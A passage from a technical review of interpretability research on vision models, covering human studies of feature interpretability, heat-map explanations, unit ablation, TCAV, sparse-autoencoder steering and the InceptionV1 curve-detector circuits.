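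$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the average activation is at the 70th percentile, a click at the 91st percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85. A click on a pixel with average activation always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of a feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP then measured how well the description matched small crops from the nine photographs, taken where the feature was most active. When several people described the same feature, a language model measured how similar their descriptions were.

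After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or practice trials, 377 participants and about 13,400 responses remained. The table gives the median for each model, except for confidence, which is an average. Clicking scores are out of 100.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Description fits the images | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
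| Descriptions agree | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S are supervised models. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, trained for general use. The two DINO models learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with text. All four foundation models scored significantly below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on the clicking task and on how well descriptions fit.

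The differences in fit are larger than they look, because a description of an unrelated feature already scores 0.19. ViT-B scores 0.083 above that baseline and SigLIP 0.063. The order is also fairly robust here. When Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other models that compare images with text, the two supervised models always came out ahead. SigLIP's features came last even when SigLIP was the scoring model.

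The clicking result is less secure. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heat maps from a different method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. It still seems likely that people find DINOv2 and SigLIP harder to interpret than ViT-B, but the claim that this holds for foundation models in general rests on a single supervised model of matching size.

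Random clicking wouldn't score exactly 0.5 either. When the average lies at the 70th percentile, 70% of random clicks fall in the lower half of the scale, and the expected score is 0.40. This puts features that are active in a small area at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did well. A bigger concern is that participants might ignore the explanation and click on the main object, which is often where an important feature is. The instructions warned them that the feature might be elsewhere, but the study had no group working without explanations, so it couldn't measure how well such clicks would score. The new task, like the old one, could therefore have different baselines for different models.

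The two tasks also support different claims. The clicking task tests a prediction about a new photograph, although participants never had to say whether the feature was active in it. The describing task only checks whether the words fit the photographs participants were looking at, and two people can agree on a wrong description.

### What predicts interpretability across six models

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that go with high scores. The best predictor was locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a few pixels. For a heat map $x$ with $n$ pixels, they measured it as

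$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the values and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, $H$ is 1 if one pixel has all the activity, 0.59 if two share it equally, and 0 if all four do. Average locality correlated with clicking scores at 0.91, with the fit of descriptions at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82. One plausible reason is that a compact patch gives people something definite to point at and name, whereas a diffuse feature leaves them guessing what the highlighted regions share.

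The formula ignores whether the active pixels are next to each other, so the researchers also measured how well the heat maps compress. Grouped activity compresses better than scattered activity. This measure correlated significantly only with agreement.

The other predictor was agreement with people on coarse similarity, for instance that a buffalo and a spider are more alike than either is to grass. On one dataset of human judgements, this agreement correlated with all three scores at about 0.85. On a second dataset, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant. Agreement with people on finer distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, did not predict any of the scores.

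Six models are very few for this kind of analysis. The main text reports 27 correlations, six of them significant. The paper calls them rank correlations, but it reports a value of 0.91, which is impossible for a rank correlation across six models with no ties. They are probably ordinary correlations, which one unusual model can inflate. Colin and colleagues point out that locality and coarse similarity may rise and fall together across these models, and if so, the data can't separate them.

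With so few models, the lack of a significant correlation is even weaker evidence that no relationship exists. The researchers conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance because none of those correlations was significant, but the three correlations with ImageNet accuracy were −0.48, −0.60 and −0.48, about as large as the −0.54 that Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models. The new results are therefore compatible with better classifiers being somewhat harder to interpret.

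Explicitly encouraging local features during training may improve results. DINOv3 was trained this way, and it scored 8.6 points above DINOv2 on the clicking task. But the two models differ in other ways too, and nobody has yet trained otherwise identical models with and without that objective.

### Feeling sure and being right

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and not only for DINOv2. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with how well descriptions fit (0.34) and how well they agreed with one another (0.30). Participants named some features confidently but inaccurately, and named others accurately despite being unsure.

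Conversely, people can predict a unit's response without feeling that they have understood the synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues asked participants how intuitive these images seemed as explanations of a unit's response to photographs. Answers varied widely and averaged neutral, even though the images clearly helped people choose correctly. Four participants said that their first gut feeling had been more reliable than careful thought.

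*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) includes user studies that compare automatic measures of clarity, similarity and polysemanticity with human perception. As with the monosemanticity score, agreement with people's impressions does not show whether people can predict what a feature will respond to.

### Predicting the classifier's decisions

Users of a classifier usually care more about its answers than about any one feature. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people predict those answers. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answer for each. Most groups also saw heat maps of the regions that mattered for the answers. Participants then predicted the answers for seven new images without heat maps, and repeated the cycle twice. Hiding the heat maps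 during the test is important because a heat map might give away the answer without teaching anything about how the classifier works.

Barez and colleagues measure utility as people's accuracy with explanations minus their accuracy without them. Colin and colleagues divide the first by the second, so a ratio of 1 means explanations made no difference.

The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from 723. Different people tested each of six heat-map methods in each of three situations. In one, a classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background. In another, a classifier separated two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The last used two species of fox that a standard ResNet-50 often confused. For the huskies and foxes, half the images shown were ones the classifier got wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the animal.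 These are the averages over the three tests:

| Task | No explanation | Best heat-map method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 60.0% | 1.00 |

Heat maps helped most when the classifier relied on something simple that people would not expect. No method was best on every set of images. Grad-CAM was best on huskies and wolves but gave no significant benefit on leaves, while a method called Saliency did the opposite. None of the six methods helped on foxes.

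One group saw heat maps unrelated to the classifier, to test whether any picture with bright patches would make people pay more attention. Their ratios were 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so the benefit of the real heat maps came from their content. Colin and colleagues add that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but these small and inconsistent differences hardly support that.

A heat map could fail because it isn't faithful, meaning that it marks regions the classifier doesn't use. Researchers commonly test faithfulness by deleting the marked pixels and measuring how much the class score drops. Heat maps that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less useful. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) reports a similar mismatch between automatic measures of explanation quality and results from human participants. Faithfulness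 could still matter, because the methods also differ in how cluttered or precise their maps are.

A cleaner test would change only faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did this with plots of time series instead of images. It gave separate groups heat maps that overlapped the decisive part of the plot by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, then had each group predict an AI's answers without being told whether they were right.

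Colin and colleagues favour a different explanation for the foxes, which is that a heat map shows which parts of an image affect the classifier's output but not which features of those parts matter. If the map highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know whether the classifier responds to their length, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But most of that pattern comes from differences between three datasets, and the fox dataset differs from the others in more ways than how similar the ears look.

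Concept-based explanations try to show what a model sees in an image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested two such methods, CRAFT and ACE, using the same training and testing on huskies and wolves, with only 22 to 32 participants per group. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants also studied explanations and then predicted a model's answers from images alone, while a control group saw no explanations.

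Participants can predict a classifier's outputs correctly without having found its actual rule, because cues that always appear together in the test photographs, such as snow and bluish light, lead to the same predictions.

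## Interventions on activations

Researchers use ablation and steering to try to change one cue inside a network without changing another, either to test a description of a feature or to change what the model does. This may be possible even when the two cues always appear together in photographs.

### Removing units

The first large ablation studies asked whether the units that are easiest to describe are also the ones a network depends on. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a unit favours one class:

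$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's highest average activation for any class, and $\mu_{rest}$ is its average activation across all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5. The researchers then ablated units in networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet, and measured how much performance fell.

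A channel's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between the two was −0.428, so removing a more selective channel tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In later layers, where one would expect to find cat detectors, selectivity and importance were unrelated.

Selective units can still matter for individual classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured the damage class by class. Ablating any single unit did not hurt overall accuracy, but it significantly reduced accuracy on specific classes. Such damage can barely change the average. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes and losing a unit lowers accuracy on only one of them, by 30 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by just 0.03 points.

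Removing any direction might harm some classes more than others, so Zhou and colleagues also removed randomly rotated directions, a control like the one in *Network Dissection*. The damage from removing units was more concentrated on individual classes than the damage from removing random directions, but units mattered only slightly more for overall accuracy.

Ablating one unit at a time can also understate the importance of units that duplicate each other's function. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes and colleagues (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few and some for none, and that different units represented some of the same features. After removing about 80% of the filters in the most important layers, they still recovered the network's accuracy to within four percentage points. Amjad and colleagues (2018) ablated several units together,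 and their results suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial after all.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that ablation can show whether a trained network relies on its selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them. They therefore penalised class selectivity during training. As they report in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need selective units to perform well, and learning them sometimes made performance worse. But a network may still use a cat detector it has learned, even if it could have performed well without one. Class selectivity is also only one kind of selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that ablating units with a strong preference for one edge orientation did more damage than ablating units with a weak preference.

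Removing units in groups partly addresses the redundancy among them. In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed the units most important for one scene class from a scene classifier. Choosing units this way guarantees that the classifier will recognise that class less well, so the informative results are how few units must be removed and how well it still recognises other classes. They found that recognising a particular scene depended largely on a small set of units.

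Bau and colleagues also applied the method to a generative adversarial network (GAN) that produces pictures of scenes. They could remove or add objects by switching small sets of units off or on, and the changes fitted the rest of the scene. Side effects are easier to notice in a generator than in a classifier, because an unwanted change appears in the picture.

### Sensitivity to a chosen concept

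Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from a concept that people choose, such as stripes, rather than from the network's existing units, as an ablation study does. The researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, records the activations each picture produces in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept direction $v$ is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations from the striped pictures.

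Let $h(x)$ be the network's "zebra" score as a function of the layer's activations $x$. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is its derivative along $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(x) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the derivative $S(x)$ is positive, so 90 out of 100 gives a score of 0.9. A direction learned from a handful of pictures may be due to chance, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures and discard concepts whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

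A derivative describes only the effect of a very small change to the photograph's activations. Suppose stripes contribute $\min(a, 1)$ to the zebra score, where $a$ is how strongly the network detects them. For a photograph with $a = 3$, the derivative is zero because slightly more or less striping doesn't change the score, but removing the stripes would lower it by 1. The TCAV score also ignores the size of the derivatives, so 90 tiny positive ones count as much as 90 large ones.

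The derivative in TCAV correctly gives the effect of a small change along $v$. Stevens and colleagues are too critical of this part of the method when they describe TCAV as correlational and unable to establish whether a concept drives the model's decisions. The larger problem is that $v$ may not be the direction for stripes. The linear classifier is trained to separate the two sets of pictures, and the direction that separates them best can differ from the direction in which activations move when stripes appear.

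Suppose a layer has two units, $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $s$ is 1 for striped pictures and 0 for others, and $n$ varies with the lighting. Subtracting the second unit from the first leaves exactly $s$, so the best classifier points along $(1, -1)$. But adding stripes to a picture moves its activations along $(1, 0)$. If the class score is $x_1 + 2x_2$, adding stripes raises it by 1, but a step of $(1, -1)$ in the classifier's direction lowers it by 1, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that stripes count against the class.

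Frederik Pahde and colleagues described this divergence in 2022 and proposed estimating the direction from how activations change with the concept, which would give $(1, 0)$ in the example. Their method doesn't help if the pictures are badly chosen, for instance if most of the striped pictures show animals and most of the random ones don't.

### Suppressing one sparse autoencoder feature

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without labelled examples. Stevens and colleagues use SAEs in a six-step intervention. A simple example has a layer of two units, no offsets, and a photograph whose activation vector is $x = (3, 1)$. The dictionary has two directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$.

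1. The encoder gives the two features activations of 2 and 1. The decoder reconstructs $\hat x = 2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$.
2. The reconstruction error is $e = x - \hat x = (0.4, 0.2)$.
3. The researcher sets the first feature's activation to 0.
4. The decoder now gives $\hat x' = (0.6, 0.8)$.
5. Adding the error back gives $x' = (1, 1)$.
6. The rest of the network runs on $x'$, and the researcher compares its output with the output for $x$.

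Without the fifth step, the output would also change because of everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and nobody could tell that apart from the effect of the feature. With it, the procedure simplifies. When only feature $k$ changes, from $z_k$ to $z_k'$, the new vector is

$$x' = x + (z_k' - z_k)\,d_k$$

Suppressing a feature is the same as steering along its decoder direction by an amount that the encoder determines for each photograph.

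Because the two directions in the example overlap, the intervention also changes the reading along $d_2$, even though the researcher didn't edit the second feature. The value that later layers read along $d_2$ falls from $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$ to $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$. In general, removing feature $k$ lowers the reading along another direction $d_l$ by $z_k\,(d_k \cdot d_l)$, which is $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ here. Most pairs of directions in a real dictionary overlap much less, but the dictionary has thousands of directions, so removing one feature can slightly change many readings.

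The intervention also doesn't fully remove the reading along $d_1$, which falls from 3 to 1. The second feature supplies 0.6 of the remainder and the reconstruction error supplies 0.4. So if suppressing a "water" feature has no effect on a classifier, the classifier may still be using water information from other features or the reconstruction error.

### Birds, beaches and a van

Stevens and colleagues used this procedure to change a classifier's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on patch vectors from the second-to-last layer of a CLIP model, and trained a linear classifier on the final class token to identify the bird species in CUB. They then selected the blue part of the bird in a photograph, found the features most active there, and suppressed the one that seemed to represent blue feathers.

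In other examples, suppressing a feature also changed the model's answer to a similar species without the trait that the feature represents. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed the answer from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, which has a gray chest. Suppressing a feature for dark necklace markings changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace.

The second set of examples comes from DINOv2 and a linear layer that assigns a label such as "sand" or "sky" to each patch of a scene. On a photograph of a beach, suppressing a "sand" feature changed the labels of the sand patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other patches mostly unchanged. Suppressing a "bed" feature changed the labels to "pillow" on the pillows and "table" on the bedspread. Suppressing a feature for cars also removed a van from the predicted labels.

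Stevens and colleagues conclude from the unchanged patches that the SAE's features are independent in practice, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. If the sand feature's activation on a patch of sky is already zero, setting it to zero changes nothing there, however much the sand and sky directions overlap. The sky could change only through attention in the one remaining layer. Its stability therefore mainly confirms that the sand feature is inactive on sky. Suppressing one of two features that are active on the same patch, as in the two-unit example, would test independence better.

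These are all demonstrations on chosen photographs. Stevens and colleagues report scores only for the two classifiers before any intervention (79.9% accuracy on birds and a mean IoU of 35.1 on scenes). They don't report how often suppressing a feature produces the predicted species, or how often it changes something else. They have put both demonstrations online, so anyone can try other photographs, and they argue that free exploration has advantages over automatic scores. But exploration can't replace a count, because a visitor who tries ten features will remember the ones that worked.

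### Measuring how precisely a feature steers

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured steering across thousands of features. CLIP can compare an image with any text, so they had it distribute probability over a vocabulary of 5,000 words for each image. They then set one feature to a fixed activation on every patch and computed the probabilities again. With $P_i(w)$ and $\tilde P_i(w)$ as the probability of word $w$ for image $i$ before and after steering, and $N$ images, the feature's steerability is

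$$S_f = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \sum_w \big(\tilde P_i(w) - P_i(w)\big)^2$$

Suppose CLIP starts with its probability spread thinly over the vocabulary, and steering moves all of it onto $n$ words in equal shares. The score is then $n \times (1/n)^2 = 1/n$, which is 1 for one word and 0.25 for four. Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, the score for ten words. A single word that gains about 32% of the probability is also enough, since $0.32^2 \approx 0.10$.

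The formula also counts lost probability. If CLIP gave "dog" a probability of 0.6 and steering spread this over thousands of other words, the score would be about 0.36, even though the feature didn't steer towards any particular word. How much this matters depends on how concentrated CLIP's probabilities were before steering.

Joseph and colleagues tested 12,000 features from the last layer at an activation of 150; higher values made no difference. They found 1,322 steerable features, or 11%. About 100 of these, including a "dragon" feature, sent practically all of the probability to one word. An "apache" feature spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue". Many other features had little effect or scattered the probability over hundreds of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that such features may need to act together with others, that steering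 may have pushed the activations far outside their normal range, or that the vocabulary may lack the right word.

High steerability doesn't guarantee that a feature has a single meaning, as Joseph and colleagues acknowledge. The formula doesn't account for how related the words are, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores 0.5, the same as one that promotes "sand" and "beach" equally. The first feature would steer precisely, but toward two unrelated concepts. A coherent feature can also score too low. One feature promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", among other words, without converging on any of them.

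They also compared coverage, meaning the share of the vocabulary that steering could reach. A quarter of the last layer's SAE features reached about 11% of the words (550), while a quarter of its neurons reached about 1% (50). This is a practical advantage, since the SAE gives an engineer more options. But the layer has 768 neurons and the SAE has 49,152 features, so the comparison was between 192 neurons and 12,288 features. There was one reachable word for every four neurons and one for every 22 features. These ratios don't show that neurons are better, because several directions may lead to the same word, so coverage grows more slowly than the number of directions. Steering along 12,288 random directions would have helped separate the benefit of the SAE from the benefit of having more directions to try.

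Features that are easy to interpret may not be the best ones to steer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a gap between interpretability and usefulness for steering in language models. Steering can also lower the quality of the output. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in a model that generates pictures from CLIP's vectors, steering with ordinary SAE features tended to produce noisier pictures than steering with the paper's modified features.

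### Correcting a reliance on hair colour or background

Joseph and colleagues also tried to correct models with steering. In CelebA, their model had to predict gender without being misled by blond hair, and in Waterbirds it had to ignore the background. To find features for the misleading property, they split the training images into those with it and those without it. They then zeroed every feature whose average activation was higher in the first group by more than a threshold.

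They chose the threshold on separate validation images in two ways. The strict criterion looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. The relaxed one put the worst group first and tolerated a loss of up to 4% in the others. They repeated the whole procedure with the model's own neurons and with random SAE features. The table gives the best worst-group accuracy from any layer:

| Ablation | CelebA | Waterbirds |
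|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78% | 22.43% |
| Selected SAE features, strict | 81.11% | 24.61% |
| Selected SAE features, relaxed | 86.67% | 36.60% |
| Selected neurons, strict | 78.89% | 22.43% |
| Selected neurons, relaxed | 80.56% | 22.43% |
| Random SAE features, relaxed | 78.89% | 22.59% |

On CelebA, the strict gain is small. The percentages fit a test set of 720 photographs with 180 in the worst group, so the improvement from 77.78% to 81.11% would be six photographs (140 to 146). It is also the best result from 58 combinations of layer and SAE, while neurons were tried only once per layer. However, pure luck is unlikely, because ablating selected features helped the worst group with at least one SAE in every layer, and ablating random features under the strict criterion never did. The relaxed result corresponds to 16 more photographs, and overall accuracy also rose, from 92.78% to 94.72%.

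The results on Waterbirds are less encouraging. The strict intervention raised worst-group accuracy by about two percentage points, and even the relaxed one left it well below the 50% expected from random guessing between the task's two possible answers. The paper's summary table also makes the strict result look better than it was, because it lists a worst-group accuracy of 24.61% beside an overall accuracy of 71.95% from a different SAE. The SAE that reached 24.61% had an overall accuracy of 68.99%, barely above the original 68.81%. The SAE that reached 71.95% lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

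Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers, before they mix with other features, and hair colour in later ones. The strict results fit this, since the best layers were 2 for Waterbirds and 7 and 8 for CelebA, but two datasets can't establish a general rule. A comparison with a supervised probe would also have been useful. The researchers already used labels for hair colour and background to choose their features, so they could have trained a probe on the same labels and removed its direction.

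The last task was to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture of something else and CLIP answers with the word. Joseph and colleagues selected 495 features, about 1% of the SAE, that respond to written text or lie in similar directions. They say that suppressing these beats the state of the art. Their own results, which give accuracy on three sets of attacked images, are less favourable:

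| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE features | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Defense-Prefix, the earlier method, inserts a learned token before the class name in CLIP's text input. Suppressing features beat it only on PAINT, by 0.01, and did slightly worse on the other two sets. The stronger result is that the two methods work well together, probably because Defense-Prefix changes the text side of CLIP and suppressing features changes the image side. Suppressing features lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, a modest drop that helps show how far the rest of the model's behaviour was preserved.

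Steering can have unwanted side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites work on language models in which steering improved safety behaviour but damaged unrelated abilities. The paper investigates whether such damage can be predicted from properties that are easy to measure beforehand, such as how often a feature is active together with others. If so, engineers could rule out bad candidates without testing every one.

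### Eight experts with a slider

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, tested whether people can use these tools on a model they haven't seen before. They gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, only one of whom had used steering before, two faulty CLIP models to correct. The participants used SemanticLens, a web-based tool that lists the SAE features behind a prediction, with example images and a short description for each. A slider changes a feature's activation from $a$ to $a(1 + m)$, so $m = -1$ removes the feature and $m = 1$ doubles its activation.

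The tool ranks features by attribution, which it calculates as

$$R = a\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

where $y$ is the model's score for the answer. This estimates how much the score would fall if someone removed the feature, on the assumption that the score changes in a straight line. Like TCAV, it uses a derivative at one point, so it can be wrong about a large change. The slider lets users check by making the change.

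One task was a typographic attack. In the other, CLIP gave a lower-status job when the person in the picture was a woman instead of a man. For each task, participants first saw only the attributions and then received the sliders. Every participant corrected both errors:

| | Typographic attack | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the problem | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
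| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

One participant corrected the typographic attack on the fourth attempt without recognising that the writing was the problem or identifying the feature responsible. Two others each fixed one task without identifying the feature. These are small but clear cases of control without understanding, even though the participants were experts using a tool designed to explain the model.

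The tool may have made this possible because it lists the features that contribute most to the wrong answer first, so a user could succeed by switching off the first few without reading their descriptions. Seven of the eight participants relied mainly on suppression, and Labarta and colleagues suspect that the ranking encouraged it. Only two tried amplifying features of the right answer. One first suppressed text features to bring "zebra" down from 72% to 11%, then amplified banana features until "banana" reached 80%.

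Labarta and colleagues point out that the perfect success rate is weak evidence about harder problems. Both faults were visible in the pictures, and participants always did the gender task second, after they had practised. A correction also counted as a success as soon as it fixed the prediction for the image on the screen. Nobody tested whether the same setting would improve or worsen predictions for other images. Three participants raised this concern, and one wanted a global score showing how much a local fix harms predictions elsewhere.

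Most participants became more careful about why they trusted an explanation. Before they had sliders, the two who expressed strong trust said that the explanations seemed plausible or consistent. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. But the study had no group that worked for the same time without sliders, so practice may account for some of the shift. Only one participant understood what the slider did to the activation. Others thought it adjusted the model's weights or fine-tuned the model.

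### Naming a feature by turning it up

Researchers can also use steering to describe a feature. Methods such as MILAN and *LINE* name a feature from the images that activate it. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, instead use vision-language models, in which a language model answers questions about a picture using the output of an image encoder. They give the encoder a blank white image, add one SAE feature's direction to its activations at every position, and ask the language model what it sees. If the feature represents intertwining branches, the model should describe branches even though the image is blank.

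The researchers tested the method on the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, using sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features each. For comparison, the same language models named each feature from the five images that activated it most. In a hybrid method, the model received those five images while the researchers steered the feature.

The researchers scored the names in four ways. They used a segmentation model to mark what a name describes in test images and compared this area with the area where the feature is active (IoU). They measured how strongly pictures generated from the name activate the feature, and how often these pictures activate it more than random photographs do (AUC). Finally, CLIP rated how well the name matches the active regions. These are the results for a middle layer of Gemma 3, when the example images show only the regions where the feature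 is active:

| Naming method | IoU | AUC | Activation by generated images | CLIP rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Top images | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Top images with steering | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |

On its own, steering did no better than the usual method on any of the four scores, and it was clearly worse on AUC. But it did much better than steering with random vectors of the same length, so the names depend on the feature's direction. The names also improved with the size of the language model, which suggests that some of the weakness comes from the model that writes them. The hybrid was best on all four scores, with the clearest improvements in the two tests with generated images.

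Steering may help most when the top images share a distracting object. The language model described one feature's top images as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but with steering it described dense, thin branches with small berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 Gemma features for which the two methods' IoU scores differed most. The language model described 125 of these features as animals when given top images with heat maps, and none when steering was used instead. They selected these features because the methods disagreed on them, so the figures don't show how common the mistake is overall. Hiding the inactive regions of the top images also cut the number from 125 to 23, without any steering. Adding steering to the heat-map version reduced it only to 116.

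When used to name a feature, top images show what activates it, while steering shows what a language model reports when the feature is much stronger than the image would justify. The two methods can fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is informative. By most of the scores, names from top images were better when steering gave a similar name. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the feature may have different causes and effects, or the blank image used for steering may have put the network in a state it never reaches with photographs.

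*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) keeps the original photograph, changes features in DINOv3, and uses a decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image. In one example from a dataset of North American birds, the reconstruction isolated a change towards bright white tail feathers, which made the description of the feature more precise. To change a feature of the class token, the researchers steer the sparse patch features that contribute to it. This changed the intended feature more consistently than moving the patches directly along the gradient, and it affected other features less. The results don't show how a classifier's decisions would change, because they only concern control over DINOv3's features.

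## Reverse-engineering circuits

Ablation and steering show what depends on a feature, but not how the network computes that feature. Circuits researchers try to read that computation from the weights. A circuit is a set of features, connected by weights, that carries out an identifiable computation, such as combining short lines into a curve.

### The claims of "Zoom In"

Olah and colleagues started this programme in 2020 with three claims, which they presented as speculative. The first is that features, which correspond to directions, are the basic units of neural networks and that people can study them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, which they call universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

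One circuit in InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads. Some units respond to left-facing heads and others to right-facing heads. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a later unit combines them to respond to heads facing either way. If this account is right, damage to one pathway should affect only animals that face one way. Circuits researchers deleted a detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right.

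The main evidence for universality at the time was that the same features kept appearing in different models. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) report in *Thread*, the introduction to the series of articles on InceptionV1, that they found curve-detecting neurons in every vision model they explored in detail. This supports the claim that features are universal more than the claim that circuits are, since two networks could detect curves by different computations.

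### Ten curve detectors

Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied one family of units in more depth than any other, in *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021). The family has ten units, each tuned to curves of a different orientation. Researchers disagreed about whether units in general detect anything meaningful, but they widely accepted that first-layer units detect edges. *Curve Detectors* presents curves as a modest step beyond edges. Curves are also easy to draw, so experimenters can make as many test images as they like.

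Several kinds of evidence indicate that these units detect curves. Images synthesised to excite them show curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. The tests with drawn curves rule out the possibility that the units respond to some texture or object that happens to be curved in photographs. All of this evidence concerns what activates the units, and none of it requires examining their weights.

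The weights provide separate evidence. A 5×5 grid of weights connects a curve unit to each unit in the layer below. Olah and colleagues found that when the lower unit detects a smaller curve of the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid form a curve, surrounded by weights that are near zero or negative. The curve unit is therefore most active when small pieces of curve line up along a bigger one. Lower units that detect the opposite orientation inhibit it.

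Line detectors contribute in a similar way. In an arch, the left side rises, the top is level and the right side falls. A unit that detects arches should have positive weights from rising lines on the left of its grid, horizontal lines at the top and falling lines on the right. For a curve in another orientation, this arrangement rotates to match. As expected, many of the units that receive input from the curve detectors detect shapes made of curves, such as circles and spirals.

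### Writing the weights by hand

The researchers tested their account of InceptionV1's curve detectors by using it to build artificial ones from scratch. A small Python program set the weights of a five-layer network with hundreds of units. The person who chose the weights did so without looking at InceptionV1's. *Curve Circuits* compares how strongly the artificial and original detectors respond to drawn curves, and reports that the artificial ones approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

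Rebuilding a circuit is stronger evidence of understanding than describing it, because a description can be vague. Someone can correctly say that a unit responds to curves without knowing how a network would distinguish a curve from a straight line. Someone who writes the weights needs a number for every connection, and if they miss a step, the unit won't work. They should also work without the original weights, because a copy could succeed due to details that nobody understood.

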